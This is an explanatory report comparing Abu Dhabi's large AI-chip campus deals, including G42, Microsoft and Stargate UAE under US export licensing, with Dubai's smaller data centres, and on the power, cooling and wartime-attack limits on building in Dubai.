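# Dubai's data centres and the UAE's deals for US AI chips

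## Why are the UAE's deals for US AI chips centred on Abu Dhabi?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates. Dubai, its commercial hub, has many data centres that serve companies and government departments. The country's largest deals for American AI chips belong to the neighbouring emirate of Abu Dhabi, the federal capital, and are for clusters that need hundreds of megawatts of electricity. News reports tend to describe both emirates' projects as the UAE's, which makes it easy to mistake one emirate's plans for the other's.

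### Emirates, data centres and licences

The federal government runs foreign policy and defence. The 1971 constitution leaves each emirate its own oil, gas and other natural resources, and Abu Dhabi and Dubai each have their own government, utility and state-owned companies. The presidency has always gone to the ruler of Abu Dhabi, now Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Emirates also sign technology deals in their own name. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi agreed a series of deals with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, after its crown prince met the company's chief executive, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

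A data centre is a building that supplies servers with power, cooling and network connections. In a colocation site, customers rent room for their own servers. A hyperscale site serves a very large cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The industry usually states capacity in kilowatts or megawatts of electrical power (The National, 2025). Some figures cover only the computing equipment (IT power), while others cover the whole site, including cooling. Announcements often don't specify which. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, who suggested thinking of one megawatt as enough to run a mid-sized language model for an entire country. The Abu Dhabi plan is for 5,000 megawatts, or 5 gigawatts (GW).

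AI chips are processors that do many multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Developers need thousands of them to train a large model, and cloud companies need thousands more to answer users' requests. The United States controls their export because they also have military uses. To ship a controlled item, the seller needs an export licence, which is the government's permission to send it to a particular recipient, usually with conditions on security and use.

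### The 2023 rule and G42's break with China

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, extended its licence requirement for advanced chips well beyond China. The aim was to stop diversion, in which a buyer in one country passes chips on to China. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a law firm's summary, explains that the rule required a licence for any destination in the regulations' country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in the more trusted groups A:5 or A:6. The firm used the UAE as its example, since the country was in D:4 and in neither of the trusted groups. Squire Patton Boggs (2023), another law firm, listed more than 40 destinations that required a licence under this test, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait. The change took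 effect on 17 November 2023, according to Gibson Dunn.

Buyers in Dubai and Abu Dhabi alike needed a licence under this rule. The emirates differed in their ability to persuade Washington to grant one, mostly because of one company.

G42 is an Abu Dhabi group of AI businesses controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Its company Khazna Data Centres builds and runs data centres. Telecompaper's *E& UAE and Core42 offer Sovereign AI Compute* describes Core42, another G42 company, as specialising in "sovereign" cloud services and AI infrastructure, which let customers keep their data and computing under national control.

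Washington was at first suspicious of G42. In January 2024 the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party sent a letter suggesting that the government put G42 on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that US suppliers may serve only under strict conditions (RetailWire, *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in UAE's G42 Amid US-China Tech Tensions*, 2024). G42 had already announced in December 2023 that it would cut its ties with China to keep working with American industry. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, in remarks that GZERO Media reproduced.

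Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 on 16 April 2024, in return for a minority stake and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) cites a Financial Times report that the investment required negotiation with the Biden administration and that G42 agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its AI infrastructure. It also cites a Bloomberg report that G42 had reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back its presence in China. The Microsoft deal therefore tightened a commitment that G42 had already made to the US government.

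The evidence for the Huawei condition comes from press reports, though a White House official, Tarun Chhabra, came close to confirming it when he told Fortune (2024) that working with Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei was "generally a positive development". Microsoft instead emphasises the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a binding contract that the two companies drew up in consultation with both governments. Microsoft says the contract commits them to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on who their customers are.

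### What Microsoft obtained

Microsoft says its spending in the UAE will total $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029. Just over $7.3 billion of that covers the period to the end of 2025, and includes its stake in G42, more than $4.6 billion of capital spending on data centres, and more than $1.2 billion of local running costs. Microsoft plans to spend the other $7.9 billion from 2026 to 2029, including more than $5.5 billion on further AI and cloud infrastructure.

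Licences granted during the Biden years let Microsoft accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 GPUs in the UAE, in a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, to be shipped as Nvidia GB300s. Because the GB300 is much faster than the A100, which dates from 2020, the second approval covers far fewer than 60,400 physical chips. Together the licences cover 81,900 A100-equivalents, or something like 26,000 H100s, since an H100 does roughly three times the work of an A100.

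Microsoft uses these GPUs to offer customers in the UAE models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It describes the GPUs' data centres as "across the country" and does not present the chips as allotted to Abu Dhabi. Its licences tied the chips to an American operator and its safeguards.

### The May 2025 framework and Stargate UAE

The much larger plan dates from President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a framework between the two governments, the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership", and a UAE-US AI campus with 5 GW of data-centre capacity on 10 square miles (26 square kilometres) of Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus and American companies would help to operate it. The computing power would go to US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and the two governments would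 work together to check customers. American cloud companies would therefore sell much of the capacity Abu Dhabi builds, in a region where the department says nearly half the world's population is within 3,200 kilometres.

The first cluster on the campus is Stargate UAE, with a planned capacity of 1 GW. Khazna is building it, and G42's partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Construction will cost $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Dubai's crown prince attended the launch, but no Dubai company is listed as a partner.

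The UAE gained access to the chips by agreeing to cut AI ties with China, Reuters reports, and by promising to invest in American data centres. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes "dual investments" in the Abu Dhabi cluster and in the Stargate sites that OpenAI and its partners are building in the United States. In July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security let the UAE government and certain companies, including G42 and Core42, receive AI chips without a licence. Its statement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), records that the UAE reaffirmed a commitment to make "matching investments" in US AI infrastructure. The statement does not give a dollar figure or define "matching", so nobody outside the two governments can tell from it whether the UAE has kept that commitment.

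Before that change G42 needed licences of its own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of large data centres, gives a higher figure, saying that G42, Oracle or both could acquire up to 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Epoch AI infers that ceiling from reports of export agreements, not from a formal authorisation.

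### How much of the campus is running

The latest public estimate, which Epoch AI updated on 23 November 2026, is that the site has no IT power in service yet. Epoch AI projected 200 MW for December. Its most recent satellite image of the site is from November 2025, so the estimate of zero is based on schedules and company disclosures.

| Part of the campus | Planned capacity | State in late November 2026 |
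|---|---|---|
| First two buildings of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | Under construction; Epoch AI projects opening in December 2026 |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 MW | No clear sign of construction in November 2025; Epoch AI projects completion in January 2028 |
| Rest of the campus | 4 GW | Announced only |

The opening date has slipped slightly. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala, promised the first 200 MW for the third quarter of 2026, and more than 5,000 people were then working on the site (The National, 2025). By June the target was the end of the year (TradeArabia, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). In September, after months of war with Iran, Khazna still planned to open in the fourth quarter (Bloomberg, published in Arabic by Al-Eqtisadiah as *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026).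 G42 estimated in October 2025 that the full gigawatt would take three years (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025), which is somewhat later than Epoch AI's projection.

Even if it is finished on time, the 200 MW first phase would be 4 per cent of the announced 5 GW. But Epoch AI expects it to hold computing power equal to 253,000 H100s, roughly ten times everything Microsoft had licences for by September 2025.

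It is much less clear who will use the other 4 GW. G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and others in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Bloomberg reported that OpenAI has since cut back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad. The first phase of the UAE campus is reportedly no longer called Stargate.

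### Money, politics, land and power

Abu Dhabi's wealth is the easiest explanation to document. Its investment company MGX raised $49 billion in July 2026 for one of the largest funds ever devoted to AI deals, and under the May 2025 deal the UAE was to invest this kind of capital in the United States. It is a plausible inference that Dubai could not have raised comparable sums. Wealth is only part of the explanation, however. Winston Ma of New York University told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can build data centres and supply the electricity, but that the projects risk becoming high-tech property with no servers inside unless they have long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers and clearly align with US rules.

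That makes a political explanation more likely. Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42, the company that wanted the chips. He also advises the president on national security and is identified in the Commerce Department's announcement as chairman of Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology. When American officials wanted assurances about Chinese equipment, he could give them on G42's behalf and had influence with the state. His posts are documented, as is the fact that American investment and chips came after G42 gave up its Chinese ties. It is still an inference that his standing caused the outcome, because no Dubai company is known to have sought chips on this scale and failed to get them. G42's prominence also first brought it a threat of blacklisting, and its concessions on China seem to have mattered at least as much as his family connection to the president.

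Land looks like the weakest of the four reasons. Abu Dhabi covers more than four-fifths of the country, and both the UAE and Saudi Arabia have advertised ample land to AI developers. But a 26-square-kilometre site would take up less than 1 per cent of Dubai. Finding a suitable plot is harder than that figure suggests, because it must be close to power lines and away from housing. No published study compares sites in the two emirates.

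Electricity is a more likely explanation, though still a guess. The Commerce Department says the campus plans to use nuclear, solar and gas power, and Abu Dhabi has the country's only nuclear station and most of its gas. Yet at full size the campus could need as much as a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. No emirate routinely has that much to spare, so Abu Dhabi would have to add or free up power for most of the 5 GW.

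Since the Iranian attacks of 2026, officials have been rethinking the plan for a single campus, and four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it will probably become a network of data centres spread across the UAE. G42 maintains that work is progressing as planned. If the project does spread out, it cannot depend on the land and power of one desert plot, whereas G42's leading role and its permission to receive chips would carry over to the new locations. Some AI capacity is already being built elsewhere. Epoch AI expects a similar data centre in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates, to open in December 2026, after a delay of more than a year. In Dubai, Microsoft has agreed to be the tenant of a data centre owned by the telecoms operator du.

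## What data centres has Dubai built, and for whom?

The du project is one of several data centres that Dubai organisations have opened or announced since 2020. The best documented belong to Moro Hub, the data-centre company of the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA), the emirate's only supplier of electricity and water. The Dubai government owns 82 per cent of DEWA through an investment fund, and sold the other 18 per cent on the local stock exchange in 2022. DEWA owns all of Moro Hub through a subsidiary, Digital DEWA. Moro Hub provides data-centre space, cloud services, hosting and IT management to DEWA and to other public and private organisations, according to DEWA's *Integrated Report 2025*.

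### Moro Hub's sites

Moro Hub launched its first solar-powered data centre at Al-Yalayis in October 2020. Dubai Media Office's *Moro Hub launches the region's first solar-powered Green Data Centre* (2020) gives its reliability rating, Tier III, but not its capacity. Tier III means staff can service any part of the power and cooling equipment without switching off the servers.

The second site is at the Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum Solar Park, DEWA's solar power complex. Dubai's crown prince opened the data centre's first phase in 2023, and his brother Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, the UAE's finance minister, opened the second on 22 January 2025.

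Moro Hub is building a third site in the Warsan district. Zawya reported that it will cover 66,000 square metres, with a planned capacity of more than 100 MW, and that DEWA expected to launch the first phase in the second half of 2026. In January 2026 DEWA's chief executive, Saeed Mohammed Al Tayer, inspected the works and approved the award of the second phase. DCPost MEA (2026) says the centre is for cloud computing and cloud hosting. DEWA describes the Warsan site as Moro Hub's fourth green data centre but doesn't name the third. It may be counting the two phases at the solar park separately.

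Warsan does not appear to have opened. No announcement of an opening had appeared by early December 2026, and Dubai usually marks such openings publicly, as when members of the ruling family opened both phases at the solar park. In October DEWA was still presenting Moro Hub to visitors at a trade exhibition as the holder of the solar park's size record, according to the newspaper Al Bayan (2026). A few weeks of DEWA's target period remain, and the first phase could already be running without a ceremony, but for now it is safest to count Warsan as under construction.

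### How much of the solar park's 100 megawatts exists

Officials have cited a capacity of 100 MW for the solar park's data centre since before construction began. In May 2021 Moro Hub signed a contract for the first phase of a centre that "has a capacity exceeding 100 megawatts", according to Dubai Media Office's *Moro Hub signs an agreement with Huawei to build the First Phase*. Two years later, on the day the first phase opened, Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed inaugurates the world's largest solar-powered data centre* again gave the capacity in the present tense. A reader could easily conclude that Dubai had 100 MW of computing in service in 2023.

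Moro Hub's green data centre will reach 100 MW, on 100,000 square metres, only after ten phases, according to Dubai Protocol's *Maktoum bin Mohammed inaugurates second phase of Moro Hub Green Data Centre* (2025). Two phases are open. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), a ranking of sustainable data centres, lists the first at 6.3 MW, without specifying whether that covers the computing equipment alone or the whole site. This seems to be the only published figure for the first phase, so it deserves some caution, but it roughly fits the official plan, in which ten phases totalling 100 MW would average 10 MW each.

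The second phase's capacity has not been published. The site now has about 13 MW if that phase matches the first, or about 17 MW if it is closer to the average of the remaining phases, so most of the 100 MW is still only planned.

The Guinness World Records title of largest solar-powered data centre is based on area, so a large building with few servers can hold it over a smaller one that does far more computing. The title also compares only centres that run on solar power. Data Centre Magazine gives the certified size as 33,311 square metres. At the 2023 opening, Dubai Media Office gave the area as more than 16,000 square metres, about half the Guinness figure, though the two numbers may cover different parts of the site.

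### Moro Hub's customers

Most of the customers Moro Hub has named are Dubai institutions, many of them state-owned. At the 2023 opening it signed agreements with two banks, Emirates NBD and Dubai Islamic Bank, and with Digital Dubai, the department that runs the emirate's online services. Dubai Islamic Bank's vice chairman said the purpose was "to host our IT workloads". Dubai Police, the environment authority, the Islamic affairs department and the state oil company ENOC all sent representatives to the 2025 opening. Dubai Protocol mentions agreements connected with that event but doesn't list who signed what, and attendance alone is weak evidence that an organisation keeps its servers there.

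The Emirates Group, which owns one of the world's largest international airlines, is a clearer case. It has signed up for colocation at the solar park and planned to start moving its data centre there from mid-2026. Moro Hub will supply rack space, power, cooling and some equipment. Dubai Media Office's *Emirates Group co-locates to world's largest solar-powered data centre* puts the electricity involved at "3,000 megawatts annually". That cannot be right as written, because a megawatt is a rate of use, not a yearly amount. The intended figure was probably 3,000 megawatt-hours a year, an average of about a third of a megawatt. The group would then need roughly 5 per cent of the first phase. If the intended figure was 3,000 kilowatts, the group would need 3 MW, which is still tiny next to an AI cluster.

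Moro Hub's newer services are also ordinary business computing. Emarat Al Youm (2026) reported that Moro Hub launched electronic invoicing for government bodies and companies in September 2026, and agreed in October to host a platform from the software company ThingsBoard on its own cloud. The platform collects and analyses data from connected devices such as meters and sensors, and Moro Hub will sell applications built on it under its own brand. A sister company, Infra X, links customers to the data centres over DEWA's network.

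Moro Hub lists AI among its services, and by 2023 it was advertising products that used ChatGPT technology. But a company can offer such products by sending requests to a model in someone else's data centre. Since the groundbreaking, officials have also suggested that the solar park would let global hyperscalers use carbon-free computing, though Moro Hub has not named a hyperscaler as a tenant there. Microsoft took part in both openings, but Dubai Media Office described it in 2023 as a technology partner.

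### Huawei's part

Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment G42 agreed to remove from its own systems, signed up in May 2021 to build the first phase of the solar park's data centre. Its regional president broke ground alongside Al Tayer, and the head of its UAE business spoke of a "longstanding partnership" when the centre opened in 2023. Later that year G42 said it would cut its ties with China. The two emirates' main state-backed data-centre groups were thus taking different approaches to Chinese suppliers, although Moro Hub had less reason to choose between China and the US because it was not asking Washington for tens of thousands of AI chips.

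The extent of Huawei's role is less clear. Data Centre Magazine credits it with the modular design that is supposed to let the site grow to 100 MW. In a modular data centre, the builder assembles much of the power and cooling equipment in a factory and adds units as demand grows. Supplying those units would not mean that Huawei also supplied the servers that process customers' data. The 2023 announcement lists Huawei, Dell and Microsoft as sources of the centre's technology for services that include cybersecurity, cloud and AI, but does not specify what each company supplied.

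The relationship with Huawei may since have become less prominent. Dubai Protocol lists Microsoft, Cisco, Dell, Deloitte and SAP among the companies at the 2025 opening, but does not mention Huawei. A guest list is weak evidence, however, and Data Centre Magazine still named Huawei as the site's technology provider in February 2026.

### du and Microsoft

In April 2025 du announced a hyperscale data centre in Dubai costing 2 billion dirhams ($544 million). The company will build and operate it, and Microsoft, the main tenant, will use it for its cloud business. According to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed witnesses announcement of hyperscale data centre* (2025), du will add capacity in several phases as demand grows. The announcement doesn't give the centre's capacity in megawatts, its address within Dubai or its opening date.

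As a rough guess, du's budget of 2 billion dirhams would pay for about 50 MW, based on the $10 million or so per megawatt that developers often quote for a building with power and cooling but no servers. A tenant like Microsoft normally brings its own servers, which are most of the cost of an AI site. At Stargate UAE's reported cost of $30 million per megawatt, the same budget would buy only 18 MW. MEED, a Middle Eastern business publication, describes the budget as covering both construction and operation, so the capacity could be lower than 50 MW.

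The project's current status is uncertain. In January 2026 Zawya still described it only as a deal that du had announced, and there is no confirmed date for construction to start or for Microsoft to move in. du operates other data centres. MEED counted five in April 2025, three in Dubai and two in Abu Dhabi.

### Dubai Silicon Oasis

Dubai's newest data centre project is also its most explicitly AI-focused. In April 2026 the Dubai Integrated Economic Zones Authority (DIEZ), which runs several of the emirate's free zones, announced a joint venture with VOLT UAE, the regional arm of a Dutch developer. Free zones are business districts with their own licensing and company rules, meant to attract foreign firms. The partners plan to build a data centre of up to 60,000 square metres in one of these zones, Dubai Silicon Oasis.

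DIEZ will provide the land and basic infrastructure. VOLT UAE will finance the data centre, lead its construction, find tenants and run it, and the French company Schneider Electric will supply electrical systems. Dubai Media Office's *DIEZ and VOLT UAE team up to develop AI-ready data centres* describes a first phase with 29 MW of "readily available capacity" and a second with another 100 MW of "committed power". Both figures most likely refer to electricity that the site can draw, because the partners have not yet built the data centre.

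VOLT's chief executive, Han de Groot, called the project a "potential AI factory", but the partners have not named a tenant or a chip supplier. "AI-ready" normally means that a building can supply each rack with enough power and cooling for AI servers, which draw many times more power than ordinary ones. The owner of such a building can still rent the space to a company that does not need AI servers, such as a bank.

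### Cloud and colocation companies

Foreign cloud companies were in Dubai well before these projects. One of Microsoft's two Azure cloud regions in the UAE is in Dubai, as is one of Oracle's two. A cloud region is a group of data centres where customers can choose to run their software, often because regulators want certain data kept in the country. The Chinese company Alibaba Cloud has operated from Dubai since 2016. Amazon also has a UAE region but does not identify it with one emirate. The American company Equinix rents out colocation space in Dubai, and G42's Khazna has sites there as well as in Abu Dhabi.

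Together these sites probably hold most of Dubai's operating computing capacity. This is an inference, because cloud companies rarely publish the electrical capacity of individual sites or the location of their chips. Some of Microsoft's licensed Nvidia chips may well be in Dubai, but the company does not break down its total by emirate.

Demand for data-centre space was strong before the war with Iran. The property consultancy Knight Frank found in October 2025 that only 2.4 per cent of capacity in the UAE was vacant, and that customers had reserved more than 60 per cent of the capacity under construction, as Zawya reported. Those figures cover the whole country, and the attacks of 2026 may have changed them.

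The Dubai-based property group DAMAC has around 6 GW of data centres planned worldwide and wants to raise that to 10 GW by the end of 2027, according to TradeArabia's *DAMAC targets 10GW global data centre portfolio by 2027-end* (2026). This portfolio is larger than the whole UAE-US AI campus. It is often confused with Dubai's own capacity, but a DAMAC site should count towards that only if it is a specific project in Dubai.

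| Site and owner | Tenants or customers | Capacity | Status in early December 2026 | AI chips confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Yalayis (Moro Hub) | Government and business clients | Not published | Open since 2020 | None |
| Solar park (Moro Hub) | Banks and government bodies; Emirates Group due from mid-2026 | First phase 6.3 MW; second not published; 100 MW planned | Two of ten phases open | None |
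| Warsan (Moro Hub) | None named | More than 100 MW planned | Under construction | None |
| Hyperscale centre (du) | Microsoft | Not published | Announced; no later stage confirmed | None |
| Dubai Silicon Oasis (DIEZ and VOLT UAE) | None named | 29 MW, then another 100 MW, planned | Announced | None |
| Cloud and colocation sites (Microsoft, Oracle, Alibaba Cloud, Equinix, Khazna) | Cloud and colocation customers | Not published by site | Open before 2026; present state unconfirmed | No figures for Dubai |

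### Dubai's capacity next to Abu Dhabi's

The Dubai projects with published plans add up to about 330 MW: 100 MW at the solar park, at least 100 MW at Warsan and 129 MW at Dubai Silicon Oasis. The 5 GW planned for the Abu Dhabi campus is about 15 times as much, or about 13 times if Dubai's total includes 50 MW for du. The total leaves out existing cloud and colocation sites, but it also includes announced capacity that may never be built.

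In late November, Dubai had more data centre capacity in service than the campus, if only because the campus had not yet opened. Moro Hub was running 13 to 17 MW at the solar park. Dubai's lead will not last long, because the campus's first 200 MW would be more than ten times that capacity.

The two emirates' sites also do different work. The chips that train a large AI model work on one task together, so developers want them close to each other, with a very large power supply. Bank payment records and airline booking systems need much less electricity, but they must be available at all hours, and their owners often want them inside the country. Everything known about Moro Hub's customers suggests that it does the second kind of work. du's centre will serve Microsoft's cloud, where customers may well use AI models, but nobody has announced a large training cluster there or anywhere else in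 Dubai.

The solar park data centre is too small for serious AI training for now. Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase in Abu Dhabi works out at the equivalent of about 1,265 H100s per megawatt. At that density, the solar park's 6.3 MW first phase would hold the equivalent of about 8,000, even if Moro Hub removed all its bank and government customers to make room. Warsan's planned 100 MW could hold more than 125,000, which would be enough if DEWA wanted to use the building for training and could get the chips.

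## How do power, heat and the risk of attack limit building in Dubai?

A 100 MW data centre, such as the one planned at Warsan, would use 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year if it always ran at full load. That is 1.4 per cent of the 62,210 GWh that DEWA generated in 2025. Dubai can produce that much extra electricity over a year without much trouble. Supplying it on a hot night is harder, because the solar panels produce nothing and the servers still need cooling.

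### DEWA's spare capacity

DEWA had 17,979 MW of generating capacity in mid-2026, including 3,860 MW of solar, according to OGN's *Dewa posts record $3.8bn revenue in H1; net profit up 15pc* (2026). Peak demand reached a record 11.39 GW in 2025, according to DEWA's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority PJSC announces record annual revenue* (2026). The reserve margin, which is spare capacity as a share of peak demand, therefore looks like a comfortable 58 per cent.

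Without the solar plants, DEWA has 14,119 MW, and the margin falls to 24 per cent, or about 2.7 GW. Excluding solar is a harsh test, because demand probably peaks in the afternoon, when the panels are working, and some of the solar park's plants store heat in molten salt to generate after dark. But it is sensible for data centres, which draw nearly as much power at midnight as at noon.

There seems to be no public figure for how much electricity Dubai's data centres use, or for how many megawatts developers have asked DEWA to connect. The roughly 330 MW of published plans would take up 12 per cent of Dubai's 2.7 GW of spare capacity. A cluster the size of Stargate UAE would need more than a third of that capacity, and the full 5 GW campus would need almost double it.

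DEWA is adding capacity, but nearly all of it is solar. In July 2026 its chief executive, Al Tayer, told Al Bayan that capacity would reach 19,029 MW by the end of the year, with clean sources making up 25.8 per cent. Those figures imply that the whole 1,050 MW increase is solar.

| Capacity | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 (planned) | End of 2030 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and other renewables | 3,860 MW | About 4,910 MW | About 8,300 MW |
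| Everything else, mostly gas | 14,119 MW | About 14,120 MW | About 14,700 MW |
| Total | 17,979 MW | 19,029 MW | More than 23,000 MW |

DEWA reported that generation in the first quarter of 2026 was 5.65 per cent higher than a year earlier. If peak demand grows by 5 per cent a year from its 2025 level, it will reach about 14.5 GW in 2030, almost as much as all the non-solar plants could supply. One year of growth at that rate adds about 570 MW, more than all the published data-centre plans combined. So unless DEWA adds a lot of storage, the city's ordinary growth could use up the night-time margin even if nobody builds another data centre.

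DEWA plans a large battery at the solar park. In 2025 it invited developers to express interest in a project combining at least 1,600 MW of new panels with a battery that could deliver 1,000 MW for six hours. There is no sign that the battery has entered service. It would help meet Dubai's evening demand, but 1,000 MW is about 9 per cent of the 2025 peak.

### What "solar-powered" can mean

At the solar park's recent rate of output, a data centre drawing 100 MW all year would need about 333 MW of solar capacity. Clean generation was 2.77 TWh in the third quarter of 2025 and, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority PJSC announces record annual revenue*, 2.18 TWh in the fourth. Adding the first two quarters of 2026 gives 10.15 TWh for the year to June. Each megawatt of solar capacity therefore produced about 2,630 megawatt-hours (MWh), or 30 per cent of what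 it would produce running at full power all year.

Those 333 MW would match the site's use over a year, but not in every season or hour. In the first quarter of 2026 they would have produced about 178 GWh, while the site needed 216 GWh. Covering that quarter would have taken about 405 MW. The site would also need at least 1,200 MWh from other sources, such as batteries, stored heat or DEWA's gas plants, during every twelve-hour night.

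A company that calls a data centre "100 per cent solar-powered" might mean several things. The data centre could run directly from solar panels and shut down at sunset, which no bank would accept. It could store enough solar electricity to run until morning. Or the owner could use annual accounting, buying or claiming as much solar electricity over the year as the building uses, and taking whatever the grid supplies at night.

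Moro Hub calls its centre at the park solar-powered but does not appear to have published hourly figures that would show what it means by this. It most likely means that solar generation matches the centre's electricity use over a year, because the centre runs all night and solar panels produce nothing after dark. Annual matching would also be easy to achieve, since the 6.3 MW first phase would need about 21 MW of solar capacity, roughly half a per cent of the park's total.

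Annual accounting is common in clean electricity purchases, but it can make a new data centre look cleaner than it is. Clean sources supplied 16 per cent of DEWA's generation in 2025. If a data centre claims solar electricity that the park was already producing, gas makes up a larger share of other customers' electricity, and Dubai's emissions still rise with the extra demand. Emissions rise less if DEWA builds new solar panels for the data centre, though gas would probably still power it for much of the night.

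### Cooling servers in summer

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and most are designed to take in air at about 18 to 27°C. In a cool country, an operator can often cool them by blowing outside air through the building, which uses little electricity beyond what the fans need. In Dubai the air is above 40°C on a typical July or August afternoon and around 30°C at night, so this method is useless for months at a time. It can work on winter nights, though the operator has to filter out dust and salt.

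The usual alternative is a chiller, which works like a large air conditioner, cooling water for the building and releasing the heat outside. It needs more electricity as the outside air gets hotter, so data centres draw the most power for cooling when everyone else in Dubai is running air conditioning too.

Evaporation can do part of the cooling more cheaply. In a cooling tower, some of the warm water evaporates and carries heat away. Each litre that evaporates removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a 100 MW site that got rid of all its heat this way would evaporate about 3.6 million litres a day. Operators also drain some of the water to stop salts building up, which might bring total use to 4.5 to 5 million litres a day, or about 1 million imperial gallons, the unit DEWA uses.

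That water would come from desalination plants. Until recently Dubai had little spare capacity. Peak daily demand reached 487 million gallons in the third quarter of 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority PJSC announces record-breaking revenue*, and capacity was then 495 million. DEWA has since opened the first part of a new plant at Hassyan. Capacity reached 555 million gallons a day by the end of March 2026, according to Al Bayan's *25.58 % نمو الطلب اليومي على المياه بدبي في 5 سنوات* (2026). A 100 MW data centre would need about 0.2 per cent of that capacity.

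Producing the water also takes little electricity. Modern desalination plants push seawater through membranes, using roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 litres. At that rate, water for the 100 MW site would take about 20 MWh a day, less than 1 per cent of the 2,400 MWh the site uses. Much of Dubai's water still comes from an older process that boils seawater and needs far more energy, but even so, water is unlikely to prevent building.

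Humidity is a bigger problem for evaporative cooling. Water evaporates slowly into damp air, and Dubai's coast is often very humid in August. A cooling tower may then cool water only to about 35°C, which is too warm for a room of ordinary air-cooled servers, so the operator still has to run chillers.

Liquid cooling makes Dubai's heat less of a problem for AI servers. An ordinary rack might draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, but a rack of the newest AI chips can draw more than 100 and produce too much heat for air to carry away easily, so builders pipe liquid to metal plates on the chips. Some of these systems can use water at 40 to 45°C, which a cooling tower can supply even on a humid day. A new AI data centre in Dubai could therefore use less electricity for cooling per unit of computing than an older building full of bank servers. It would still need some chilled air for the parts the liquid doesn't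 reach, and converting an older building to liquid cooling is expensive.

The industry measures this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power the whole site uses divided by the power its computing equipment uses. A 100 MW site has 67 MW for computing at a PUE of 1.5 and 80 MW at 1.25.

Developers usually advertise a target PUE, the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computing equipment uses. The target assumes a full building over an average year. PUE is higher in a half-empty building, and in almost any building in August, when DEWA's grid is under most strain. Gulf operators rarely publish measured figures for individual sites, so the targets are hard to check. The difference matters even for Moro Hub's first phase. If its 6.3 MW covers the whole site, a PUE of 1.5 would leave only 4.2 MW for servers.

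### The drone strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A nearby strike damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain. AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire. On 2 March it said that drones had "directly struck" the two UAE sites (statement reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*). AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power, and expected a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes it as highly likely that Iran targeted the UAE sites deliberately.

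AWS divides its UAE cloud region into three "availability zones", separate sites that are supposed to back each other up. Iranian drone strikes knocked two of them offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the arrangement failed because the drones damaged several sites at once, though it works well against a fire or a power cut at one site. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages spread to banking and payments.

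Which emirate the drones hit is less certain. The day after the attack, *Amazon UAE Data Centre Catches Fire Amid Iranian Air Strikes* (Tanner, 2026) placed the burning data centre in Dubai. But satellite images in *Ground Truth* (SynMax, 2026) show a change to the roof of an AWS building in Abu Dhabi's Khalifa Industrial Zone. SynMax, an imagery company, found no change at other data centres it checked in the UAE and Bahrain, although its images could miss damage smaller than a few metres across. AWS's statements identify only the country. The images are better evidence than an early news report, so at least one of the two sites was probably in Abu Dhabi. The other could have been in either emirate.

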